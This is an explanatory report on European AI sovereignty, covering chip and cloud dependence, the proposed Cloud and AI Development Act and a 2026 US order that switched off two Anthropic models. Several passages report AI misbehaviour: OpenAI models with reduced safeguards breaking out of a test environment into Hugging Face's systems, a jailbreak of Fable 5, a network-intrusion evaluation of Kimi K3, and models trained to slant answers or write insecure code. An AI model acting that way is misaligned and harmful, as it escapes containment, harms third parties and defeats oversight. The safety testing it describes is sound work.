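# European AI sovereignty and the investment that safe AI needs

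## How advanced AI is made, and why Europe worries about dependence

AI sovereignty is the ability of a state, or a union of states, to decide how people use artificial intelligence (AI) on its territory, and to keep using it, without a foreign government or company being able to prevent either. The European Union is far from this. Its leaders worry that it relies too heavily on American companies for AI and cloud computing and on Asia for microchips, according to Fortune's *European Union launches new tech sovereignty package* (2026). They are now putting public money into supercomputers, data centres, chips and models, and hope to attract far more private money. That investment does not necessarily fund the research needed to make advanced AI safe, because a country can own many computers and still have few people studying how AI goes wrong.

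Building an advanced AI model requires a long chain of inputs. Europe leads the world in the first but buys most of the later ones from abroad.

### Chips, data centres and cloud software

The chain starts with the machines that make chips. Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light because its wavelength is very short. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines. According to ASML's *Our business strategy*, a laser turns tiny droplets of tin in a near vacuum into plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun, which emits EUV light. The newest machines do this 60,000 times a second. Almost every material absorbs EUV light, so ASML worked with the German company Zeiss on mirrors made of more than 100 layers. ASML's revenue in 2025 was €32.7 billion. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, the company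 can raise production only gradually because it depends on suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf, another German firm.

Despite this monopoly, Europe depends on other regions for AI chips. AI models need accelerators, which are chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), built to perform huge numbers of multiplications. The major vendors are the American companies Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD and the Chinese company Huawei, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI computing. The American companies mostly design their chips and pay factories in Asia to make them, above all TSMC's in Taiwan. The EU accounts for less than 10% of the world's semiconductors, according to the European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), and relies almost entirely on the United States and Asia for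 the most advanced ones, including AI chips. European companies are strong in power electronics, microcontrollers and sensors, which cars and factories need. The Commission wants a first leading-edge plant in the EU, but pilot production there would begin between 2030 and 2033 at the earliest.

Accelerators differ so much in speed that simply counting them is nearly useless, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI (2026) compares peak rates of 8-bit arithmetic, so a chip with twice the H100's rate counts as two. This is the best common unit available, but it leaves out memory and the connections between chips. Ten thousand H100-equivalents scattered over twenty sites are much less useful for training a model than ten thousand in one hall. The world had around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use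 most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Accelerators run in data centres, and the industry measures data-centre capacity in megawatts or gigawatts because electricity supply is a major limit on what they can do. The EU had about 12.4 gigawatts of commercial capacity in 2025, almost 3 gigawatts short of demand, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). That was 20% of the world's capacity, compared with 42% for the United States, which has an economy of similar size. Nearly two-thirds of the EU's capacity is in Germany, France, the Netherlands and Ireland. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of the country's electricity in 2025, and fear of overloading the grid has led to a de facto moratorium on new ones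 in Dublin, which has reportedly stalled €8–10 billion of planned investment.

A data centre in Frankfurt may be full of Microsoft's servers, so a data centre's location is a poor guide to who controls its capacity. The European Commission expects Amazon, Microsoft and Google to account for 65% of demand for European data centres by 2028. These companies also have far more to spend than European providers. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 alone, while OVHcloud, a large French provider, invested €361.4 million in its whole 2025 financial year.

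Few organisations that use AI own the machines it runs on. Most rent them through the cloud, which provides computing on demand over a network. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) divides these services into infrastructure (a virtual computer, on which the customer installs everything), platforms (tools for building and running one's own applications) and finished applications such as office software. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold around 70% of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there since.

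The American providers had a head start, helped by their own government. The European Commission points to a $600 million contract that the Central Intelligence Agency gave Amazon in 2013, well before European demand took off. The Americans also offer more services. Amazon has around 200 cloud services, while OVHcloud and Scaleway, another French provider, have around 80 each. The Commission judges the European providers' basic services to be as good, but finds gaps in their ready-made platforms for AI. Customers who want to switch providers are held back by charges for moving data out, proprietary formats and staff trained in only one company's tools.

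### Data, people and the finished model

Training a model takes data, such as web pages, books, computer code, images, and answers that people write or grade. Europe depends less on any one supplier for data than for any other input. Developers gather much of it from the open internet, and European hospitals, manufacturers and public authorities hold records that nobody else has.

Europe also trains its own researchers, but they can leave. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, observe that experts tend to move to the countries with the greatest rewards and the most powerful computers. This has long favoured the United States, but its pull may be weakening. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an 89% fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving there, including an 80% drop in 2025 alone.

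The model itself is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. The developer runs a passage of text through the model, which predicts the next fragment of a word. A program measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. Thousands of accelerators repeat this over trillions of words, for weeks or months. The developer then trains the model further by rewarding answers that people or automatic checks have judged good.

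Inference is running the finished model to answer a user's request, with its parameters unchanged. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took. A small model can run on an ordinary computer, but a large one needs powerful servers, and answering hundreds of millions of users takes a lot of computing in total.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Woodward and Rogoyski give Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok as examples, all from American companies. They say the cost of frontier AI multiplies by 2 to 3.5 every year, or by 8 to 43 over three years. They also say the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind such systems. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral AI, in Paris. The European Commission reports that Mistral has warned that a lack of data centres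 could become an obstacle to developing and using AI in Europe.

The developers of the leading American models do not release the weights. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Meta and other American companies pioneered the practice, and Chinese companies now lead it. A European ministry that runs an open-weight model in its own data centre no longer needs the developer's permission or goodwill, but it still needs hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips from the American company Nvidia, and running the model would take more memory.

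Most people use AI models through a website, an app or a programming interface and never handle the weights. The provider decides which version they get, what it costs and whether they get it at all. In June 2026 a US export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for users everywhere. A more common risk is that a supplier raises its prices. After the American company Broadcom bought VMware, whose software lets one machine do the work of many and has few European substitutes, users reported price rises of 800% to 1,500%, according to the European Commission.

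### What safety research is

Safety research is work to find out whether AI systems behave dangerously, why they do, and how to prevent it. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did the first of these when they tested Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the two bodies had the model attack a simulated company network, where a complete break-in required 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the break-in once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest completed it six or seven times in ten. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the American models would attack in ordinary use, because the testers had switched off safeguards that users would normally meet. But Kimi K3's own safeguards did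 not stop it from trying, and the test showed that a model with downloadable weights could break into a weakly defended network on its own.

Other safety research examines why a system did something dangerous and what would have stopped it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test environment it believed was isolated, had obtained credentials, found an unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the decision to disable the safeguards and poor isolation, whereas much of the press wrote that the models had gone rogue. They think any organisation can practise containment on its own machines without owning a frontier model. If they are right, Europeans can do some useful safety work whether or not Europe ever builds such a model.

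### Who acts in Europe

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws and manages most EU programmes. The European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 member states, amend and adopt the laws. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The member states keep considerable practical power because they grant building permits, oversee electricity grids and hold most of the tax revenue.

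The EU and participating states buy and run supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). Its largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, came fifth in the TOP500 world ranking of November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second machine of that class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027. The ranking slightly overstates Europe's position in AI computing, because it is based on a test of scientific calculation and many of the companies with the biggest AI clusters do not enter. EuroHPC also runs the AI factories, which are supercomputing sites with support services for AI users, and is preparing the much larger and mostly privately financed AI gigafactories.

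The EU sets its budget for seven years at a time. The current budget runs from 2021 to 2027 and includes Horizon Europe, which pays for research, and the Digital Europe Programme, which pays for digital infrastructure. Projects to meet needs that nobody foresaw in 2020 have to compete for money with programmes already under way, or wait until 2028.

The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020 and runs its own AI policy. It has the AI Security Institute, and Google DeepMind is based in London, although an American company owns it. Industry figures for "European" data centres usually include Britain, unlike EU figures, so the two are easy to confuse.

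### From the Draghi report to the Technological Sovereignty Package

Europe's worry about dependence began with chips, and shortages during the pandemic led the Commission to propose a European Chips Act in February 2022. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, extended the argument to cloud and AI on 9 September 2024, in a report on European competitiveness requested by Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. *With AI, EU has opportunity to capitalise on digital, says Draghi* (Kroet, 2024) reports his finding that around 70% of foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build products) had come from the United States since 2017. Draghi considered the cloud market lost but thought AI still offered Europe an opening. He also warned that the EU could become "completely dependent on AI models developed abroad", as quoted in heise online's *Draghi competition report*.

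Draghi wanted the EU to keep a foothold in areas where it needs sovereignty, such as security and encryption, and to expand its computing capacity, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). He did not propose that Europe make everything itself, and much of his case was about growth.

The Commission took up his findings in the Competitiveness Compass of 29 January 2025, which made reducing dependencies one of its three pillars. In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, with much of the money expected to come from private investors. The AI Continent Action Plan of 9 April 2025 covered computing, data, skills, the development and adoption of AI, and simpler rules. It aimed to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.

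By then, Donald Trump's return to the White House and growing concern about reliance on foreign technology had turned attention from growth towards digital sovereignty, according to *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026) by CERRE, a Brussels think tank. CERRE was uneasy about this shift. Draghi's recommendations were making slow progress, and CERRE warned that badly targeted support for European copies of American services could take money away from fields in which Europe might lead.

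The Commission presented its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June 2026, after several postponements. The package consists of two proposed laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, together with a strategy for open-source software and a roadmap for digital technology and AI in energy (*Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). Von der Leyen said that Europe could not risk depending on others for the technology behind its hospitals and energy grids. The new laws would govern the infrastructure AI runs on and leave the risks of AI systems to the AI Act (Digital Watch, *The EU's Tech Sovereignty Package and the future of European digital power*).

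Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that most of the sums in the announcement, including an extra €120 billion for semiconductors, are targets for investment the Commission hopes to attract, not money it has committed or spent. Parliament and the Council must still agree on both laws. On 18 November 2026, European Parliament Research listed the Cloud and AI Development Act as legislation in progress.

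## What sovereignty means for AI, and how to test a claim to it

Europeans who call for technological sovereignty do not all want the same thing. The German political scientists Julia Pohle and Thorsten Thiel traced the idea's history in *Digital sovereignty* (2020) and found that governments use the term to argue for national security, companies to argue for help against foreign competitors, and campaigners to argue for people's control over their own data. Before the Technological Sovereignty Package came out, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observed that the definition depends on whom in Europe one asks. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre defines EU digital sovereignty as the capacity for "strategic independence in the digital domain" while staying open to global networks, but nearly any policy could be said to serve that aim. Critics of the proposed Cloud and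 AI Development Act complain that it uses the word 72 times without defining it.

This vagueness helps politicians build coalitions, but it does little to help a ministry choose an AI service. The ministry could be getting any of five things, and having one does not guarantee the others.

### Five meanings that can come apart

Data residency means that machines in a given territory store and process the data, whoever operates them. It is the easiest of the five to check, and American cloud companies have sold it for years. A German hospital that keeps its records on Microsoft's servers in Frankfurt has only data residency. Microsoft, an American company, can change the software or close the account, American authorities can demand the records, and the chips are foreign. The European Commission concedes that keeping data in Europe has only partly met the needs of public bodies.

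Operational control means that the people who run a system, update it and can switch it off answer to European entities. A French bank that owns a data centre in New Jersey and runs it with its own engineers has operational control without data residency. It also lacks legal immunity, because American courts have jurisdiction over what happens in the United States.

Legal immunity means that no foreign law can compel the operator to hand over data or stop the service. American companies find this the hardest thing to offer, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data from a company under US jurisdiction even if the company stores it abroad. Data can have legal immunity even when it is stored in another country. Estonia, for example, keeps copies of important government databases in Luxembourg under a treaty that protects them much as international law protects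 an embassy. The operator does not strictly have to be European either. A Japanese-owned provider could offer legal immunity if Japanese law gave the Japanese government no power over the data or the service.

Self-sufficiency in AI means making all the essential parts at home, including chips and software. No country has managed this for frontier AI. The United States depends on Taiwanese chip factories, which depend on Dutch machines. Even full self-sufficiency would not be enough for sovereignty. If Europe made its own accelerators and sold them all to Amazon, European ministries would still be renting computers from an American company.

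Europe has leverage when other countries need something that only Europe can supply, such as ASML's EUV machines. The Netherlands would have this leverage even if every Dutch ministry ran on Microsoft's cloud. However, leverage can only deter a cut-off, and it works slowly. A foreign government can stop a cloud service within hours, while a halt in EUV machine deliveries would take months or years to reduce the supply of chips. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives Washington some leverage too.

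If the aim is to keep using AI whatever a foreign government does, operational control and legal immunity matter most in the short run. AI chips already installed in a European data centre keep working after the manufacturer stops selling them, but a service run from abroad can stop immediately. Self-sufficiency matters more over several years, as the chips age and other countries buy better ones.

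### The Act's four assurance levels

The Cloud and AI Development Act would turn some of these meanings into criteria auditors can check. Public bodies would have to use cloud services that meet one of four "Union assurance levels". According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the rules would also cover AI systems that a provider hosts and operates remotely, so a chatbot that civil servants use through a browser would be covered. The idea builds on national schemes, notably France's SecNumCloud label for secure cloud services, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*.

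| Level | Main demands | Who checks | Can a foreign-controlled provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company, equipment and customer data in the EU | The provider, then usually a national authority | Yes, with one exception concerning software flaws |
| 2 | Staff and technical support in the EU as well; safeguards against foreign access and interruption | An independent auditor, then a national authority | Yes, if it shows that its owner cannot reach the data or disrupt the service |
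| 3 | No foreign control; staff who are EU citizens | As for level 2 | Only if the Commission has approved the country that controls it |
| 4 | European control of the software supply chain, free of foreign interference | As for level 2 | Rarely |

Level 1 in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) is mostly a data residency requirement. It covers the customer's files and telemetry, the records that a service collects about its own use, but lets the provider use support staff outside the EU. One criterion, which seems aimed at China, requires a foreign-controlled provider to guarantee that its home country does not make it report software flaws to the authorities before any known attack has used them. China has required such reports since 2021, so level 1 would probably shut out Alibaba but not Amazon.

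Level 2 is meant to secure operational control, and some protection from foreign law, without excluding foreign owners. A foreign-controlled provider must show that its owner cannot read customers' data, interrupt or degrade the service, or make the provider obey foreign sanctions that have no basis in EU or national law. Every provider at this level must list its software components and block remote features that could disrupt the service. It must also submit security-relevant foreign components to source-code audits and have a plan for replacing a vendor that fails or that a foreign government cuts off.

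Level 2 also forbids using data generated by the service to train AI systems that foreign companies operate. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Warso and Irion, 2026), a critical study for Open Future, points out that this ban does not explicitly cover all customer data. It also does not expressly stop a provider from training its own AI on that data within the EU.

Level 3 excludes foreign control and requires staff to be EU citizens. Staff who handle classified information also need security clearance where appropriate. *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes Level 4 as full European development and control. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes it as full transparency and control of the supply chain, with defence among its uses.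 The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expects that few non-European providers could reach Level 4 unless they set up European structures with enough legal and organisational independence.

The criteria at all four levels cover software but not hardware, so a provider could qualify for level 4 while running entirely on American chips. Public buyers of innovative cloud and AI services would have to give bidders some credit for using European hardware, but this credit must not decide who wins the contract.

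Member states would have a year from the Act's entry into force to work out which public activities help to preserve "public order" and which level each needs, and they would repeat this every two years. Tourism marketing and general administration would need only level 1. Level 2, 3 or 4 would apply to activities that matter to public order in fields such as energy, health care, research, policing and defence. Warso and Irion estimate that about 70% of public-sector activity would stay at level 1.

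The assessment remains a national responsibility, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. But the European Commission would set the method and could overrule a government that chose an inappropriate level. A public body that had to change provider would get at most 12 months to do so. It could buy an unrecognised service if no recognised one met its needs, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bidder, or if the cost would be disproportionate. Private companies in critical sectors, such as banks and energy firms, could carry out similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later make these compulsory for some of them.

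To be recognised at level 1, a provider assesses itself and publishes a declaration. A small or medium-sized company's declaration counts automatically across the EU, while a national authority checks other providers' declarations. At the higher levels, the provider pays an independent auditor, who must review the result every year. The national authority then has 60 days to judge the evidence, other member states have another 60 to object, and the Commission can settle disputes.

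Non-EU companies can enter levels 1 and 2 through a subsidiary in the EU. For level 3, the Commission must first approve the country that controls them. The EU must have decided that the country's data protection is adequate. The country must have no measures that conflict with EU rules on access to data or that hold back the provider's best technology. It must also have none that could force a provider to interrupt its service or apply sanctions the EU does not accept. Finally, it must open its cloud market and public contracts to European companies.

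Britain, Japan and Brazil already have the data-protection decision. Wilson Sonsini considers it unclear whether the EU's data agreement with the United States would be enough. The conditions on interruption and technology look harder for the United States to meet after the export-control order that shut off two Anthropic models. The Commission would still decide, and the United States could press it for approval during a trade dispute. Warso and Irion want the Commission to hold a public consultation and publish its reasoning for each country.

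### Where the Act stands, and a second definition

None of this is law yet. The Act's co-rapporteurs, the two members who lead Parliament's work on it, have written a draft report. On 11 November, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) described the lawmakers' aim as greater European control over essential technologies and growth for Europe's own tech industry. Cattan's favourable opinion piece, *The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'* (2026), says the draft closes loopholes, makes risk assessments more consistent and strengthens the audits. Public authorities would have to justify choosing closed software over open source, and the duties of private companies would move closer to those of public bodies. In one article of the draft, the co-rapporteurs replace the Commission's "AI first" principle with support for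 AI where it is "demonstrably suitable, secure and proportionate" to users' needs.

The rest of Parliament can still change the draft. The Irish presidency of the Council has produced two sets of amendments that are not yet public, and Cattan urges Parliament not to follow the Council's direction. The European Commission expects most of the rules to apply within a year of publication, but its target for moving highly critical public uses to sovereign services is 2035.

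The tender for the AI gigafactories instead defines sovereignty as mastery of key technologies together with autonomous control and oversight. Control and oversight resemble operational control, and a bidder can document them with ownership papers, staffing plans and a list of who holds administrator rights. Mastery is harder to define, because it could mean the ability to make the technology or the ability to run it well. No European site full of advanced accelerators could meet the first standard today, while a skilled team with American machines would easily meet the second.

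### Four hard cases

The table below applies the five meanings to four arrangements that a seller or a politician might call sovereign.

| Case | Data residency | Operational control | Legal immunity | Self-sufficiency | Bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud company's European subsidiary, staffed by EU citizens | Yes | Partly: the staff are local, but the parent supplies the software and can replace the managers | No: US law reaches the parent | No | No |
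| European-owned data centre full of Nvidia chips | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the owner has no business under foreign jurisdiction | No | Little: other buyers want the same chips |
| French developer with foreign shareholders | Depends on where its models run | Yes, unless the shareholders gain control | Depends on the shareholders' rights and on its business abroad | No: it needs American chips | Some, if foreign customers come to rely on its models |
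| Chinese open-weight model on European machines | Yes | Yes, if Europeans run the machines | Yes, if the operator is free of foreign jurisdiction | No: the model is Chinese and the chips are usually American | No |

The American subsidiary is the most disputed case. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reported that no US provider could legally meet the Act's standards because of the CLOUD Act. That is too broad, since level 1 has no condition about foreign governments' access to data. Level 2 does have one, and a company might try to meet it by encrypting the data and leaving the key with the customer, so that it has nothing readable to hand over. This works well for stored files but less well for AI, because a model normally has to process a document in readable form. Some chips can shield data while they process it, but the customer then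 has to trust the American chip maker. Warso and Irion conclude that level 2 leaves room for American "sovereign cloud" offers. In practice, whether an offer qualified would depend on how much proof auditors demanded.

The hall full of Nvidia chips does better than one might expect. Making the chips does not give Nvidia access to the data. The US government could block replacements and software updates, but the site would decline over years, giving its users time to look for alternatives. Warso and Irion criticise the Act for ignoring hardware, arguing that dependence on hardware and dependence on software are closely connected. They have a point, since developers rely heavily on Nvidia's software to program its chips. But if the Act required European accelerators now, public bodies would have nothing competitive to buy.

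For Mistral AI, the French developer, the Act's test is who controls the company. Mistral has foreign investors. A minority stake does not normally give an investor control, but special voting rights or a takeover could. A developer that opens an American office and serves American customers also comes under some American jurisdiction, whoever owns it. Both control and jurisdiction can change from one year to the next, which is a good reason for annual audits.

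The Chinese model does better than the American subsidiary on operational control and legal immunity. When a ministry runs Kimi K3 on its own machines, Moonshot AI cannot see the questions or switch the model off, and Beijing cannot order it to do either. The ministry needs China only for the next version. Many people would still hesitate to call this arrangement sovereign, I think because none of the five meanings covers how the model behaves.

 

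The developer chose the training data and could have trained the model to slant its answers about Taiwan or write insecure code in certain situations. Nobody can yet read a model's weights the way an auditor reads source code, so finding out what such a model will do takes safety research, which the criteria for levels 1 and 2 do not require. The AI Act covers these risks but not sovereignty. A European buyer therefore needs separate tests for sovereignty and safety, and a service could pass the sovereignty test while running a model that nobody in Europe has examined.

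### Objections and replies

Foreign technology companies see the EU Cloud and AI Development Act as protectionist. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, makes this objection for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google. Defenders can reply that foreign-owned providers could still compete for the roughly 70% of public activity at level 1, and for some of the rest. RUSI adds that China and the United States also control what their public sectors may buy, although the American scheme, FedRAMP, is mainly about security.

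The charge of disguised protectionism is partly right, but the Commission hardly disguises it. One of its stated objectives is to raise European providers' market share by 2035. The proposal probably ties the higher levels to public order because the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement allows exceptions for public order, but not for helping domestic industry. Warso and Irion want to remove the public-order threshold or define it broadly. This would let more public bodies insist on independence from foreign providers, but it would also make the Act easier to challenge.

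Sovereign services have a reputation for being expensive, and RUSI warns that companies sheltered from global competition may become uncompetitive. European providers say their prices are competitive for comparable services. The proposal includes an exception that lets an authority avoid "disproportionate cost", but it sets no threshold. The proposed Industrial Accelerator Act presumes that a cost difference of more than 25% is disproportionate, according to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. The Belgian law firm expects rivals to challenge authorities that use the exception. Providers that are cheap now may also raise their prices later, as happened to VMware's customers.

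With AI, the larger drawback may be lower quality. A defence ministry restricted to level 3 or 4 could not simply rent the leading American models from their developers or run them itself. RUSI reports the counterargument that an inferior tool may be better than an untrustworthy one. Governments would choose the level for each task, but RUSI doubts that they could justify putting any national security work below the highest level. Governments could also claim that no adequate alternative exists and buy the American model. If they did this often, the strictest rules would affect the most advanced AI less than other AI.

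Other critics think the Act is too weak. They worry about "sovereignty washing", or selling a service as sovereign when it offers little more than data residency. Warso and Irion fear the Act would cap what public bodies can demand, and expect it to preserve the status quo. The Act's supporters can answer that audits, a public register and fines would make false claims riskier. *Cloud AI Development Act*, a paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, welcomes the four levels but calls for objective and verifiable criteria. The telecoms operators' association Connect Europe (2026) asks for requirements that are "ambitious but proportionate".

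The EU has failed to agree on such criteria before. Work on a cybersecurity certificate for cloud services began in 2020 and stalled when member states disagreed about sovereignty requirements. Levels 2 and 3 depend on that certificate. Until it exists, providers would have to use national certificates or, in countries that have none, prove their security to the auditor.

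## Access that another government can withdraw

The Commission proposed its four assurance levels on 3 June 2026, partly to protect public bodies if a foreign government orders a provider to stop its service. Nine days later, the US government issued such an order.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of trusted organisations that use Anthropic's models for cyber defence.

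At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick now required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was switching off both models for everyone, because that was the only way to be sure of complying. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Businesses that rented the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic, not the platforms.

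Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had been alarmed by a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws it uncovered minor.

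Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government did not publish evidence against it. If Anthropic is right, the order removed access to a capability that attackers could easily get from other models.

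Some observers suspected that a grudge motivated the June order. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, during a quarrel over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

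On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of partners, and Anthropic's foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The organisations that regained access were American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. He lifted all the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 took longer to return for foreigners, and on 30 June, when it no longer needed a licence, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on when to readmit its international partners.

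### Why the letter was legally new

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, and the department does not have to publish a rule or invite comments first. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic, by contrast, covered every foreigner in the world.

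It also treated using a model as exporting it, although the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that advice is still on its website, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that members thought the department lacked that power.

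The government's best argument for treating access as an export is probably distillation. A rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access may gradually give the technology away. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that, under the same rules, showing a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program doesn't count as an export, even though a patient engineer could work back from it to the source code.

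An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never decide whether it was lawful. I doubt the legal uncertainty protects Europeans much, because even an unlawful order has effect until a judge suspends it, and Congress could still pass the bill.

### How Europeans responded

The European Commission's first response was mild. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier agreed that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said measures to address these concerns "should not be discriminatory against partners", Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. The next day Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technological sovereignty, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to China Daily (2026).

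Brussels then opened talks with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the bodies that lost access, although it also says ENISA was still negotiating for access a few days earlier. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one.

National politicians were blunter. Fortune (2026) reported that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz.

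President Emmanuel Macron was more ambivalent. At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, he said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He asked the US government to share its best AI with other democracies, and promised more money for French AI in case it did not.

Macron's ambivalence makes sense, because European governments also want someone to be able to stop a dangerous model. The EU's own AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that these powers rest on a published law, whereas a US executive order of 2 June lets officials preview models that cross a classified threshold. Europeans could reasonably accept that Washington may halt a model and still object to secret criteria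 and a ban based on nationality.

### What the case proves

The case shows that the US government can cut off its allies' access to a frontier model within hours, without published criteria, and that the developer will comply. The government can also restore access selectively, starting with Americans.

American users lost the models too, and the order concerned a safety problem, however serious that problem was, so the episode does not prove that Washington would cut Europe off on purpose. Afek Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, thinks officials may have used export controls because they wanted to stop Fable 5 for everybody (*What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, 2026). Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard American process for judging a model's risks. In a trade dispute,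 Washington would presumably leave American users connected and could keep Europeans out for much longer.

The damage was also small. Some businesses had to stop work midway, but Anthropic's older models stayed available, as did OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Shamir considers comparable to Fable 5. European public bodies had not yet built much on the leading American models. Shamir makes an exception for cyber defence, where the best model can find weaknesses that others miss.

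Woodward and Rogoyski think it was not a one-off, because governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. OpenAI's experience supports their view. At the government's request, the company initially released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Officials limited access without an export order, and an informal request leaves foreign customers with even less to challenge.

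### Two precedents

Satellite navigation is the older precedent. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny access in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China have spent tens of billions of dollars between them on systems of their own, called Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even close allies will pay to duplicate something they all need if one country controls it, because no promise of access is fully credible.

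Advocates of European AI can take encouragement from Galileo, but I think it makes the task look too easy. Europe could pay for Galileo largely once, because a navigation signal that is accurate today will still be useful in ten years if someone replaces the satellites. A frontier model falls behind within months, so Europe would have to keep paying for new ones, and the cost of each new model keeps multiplying.

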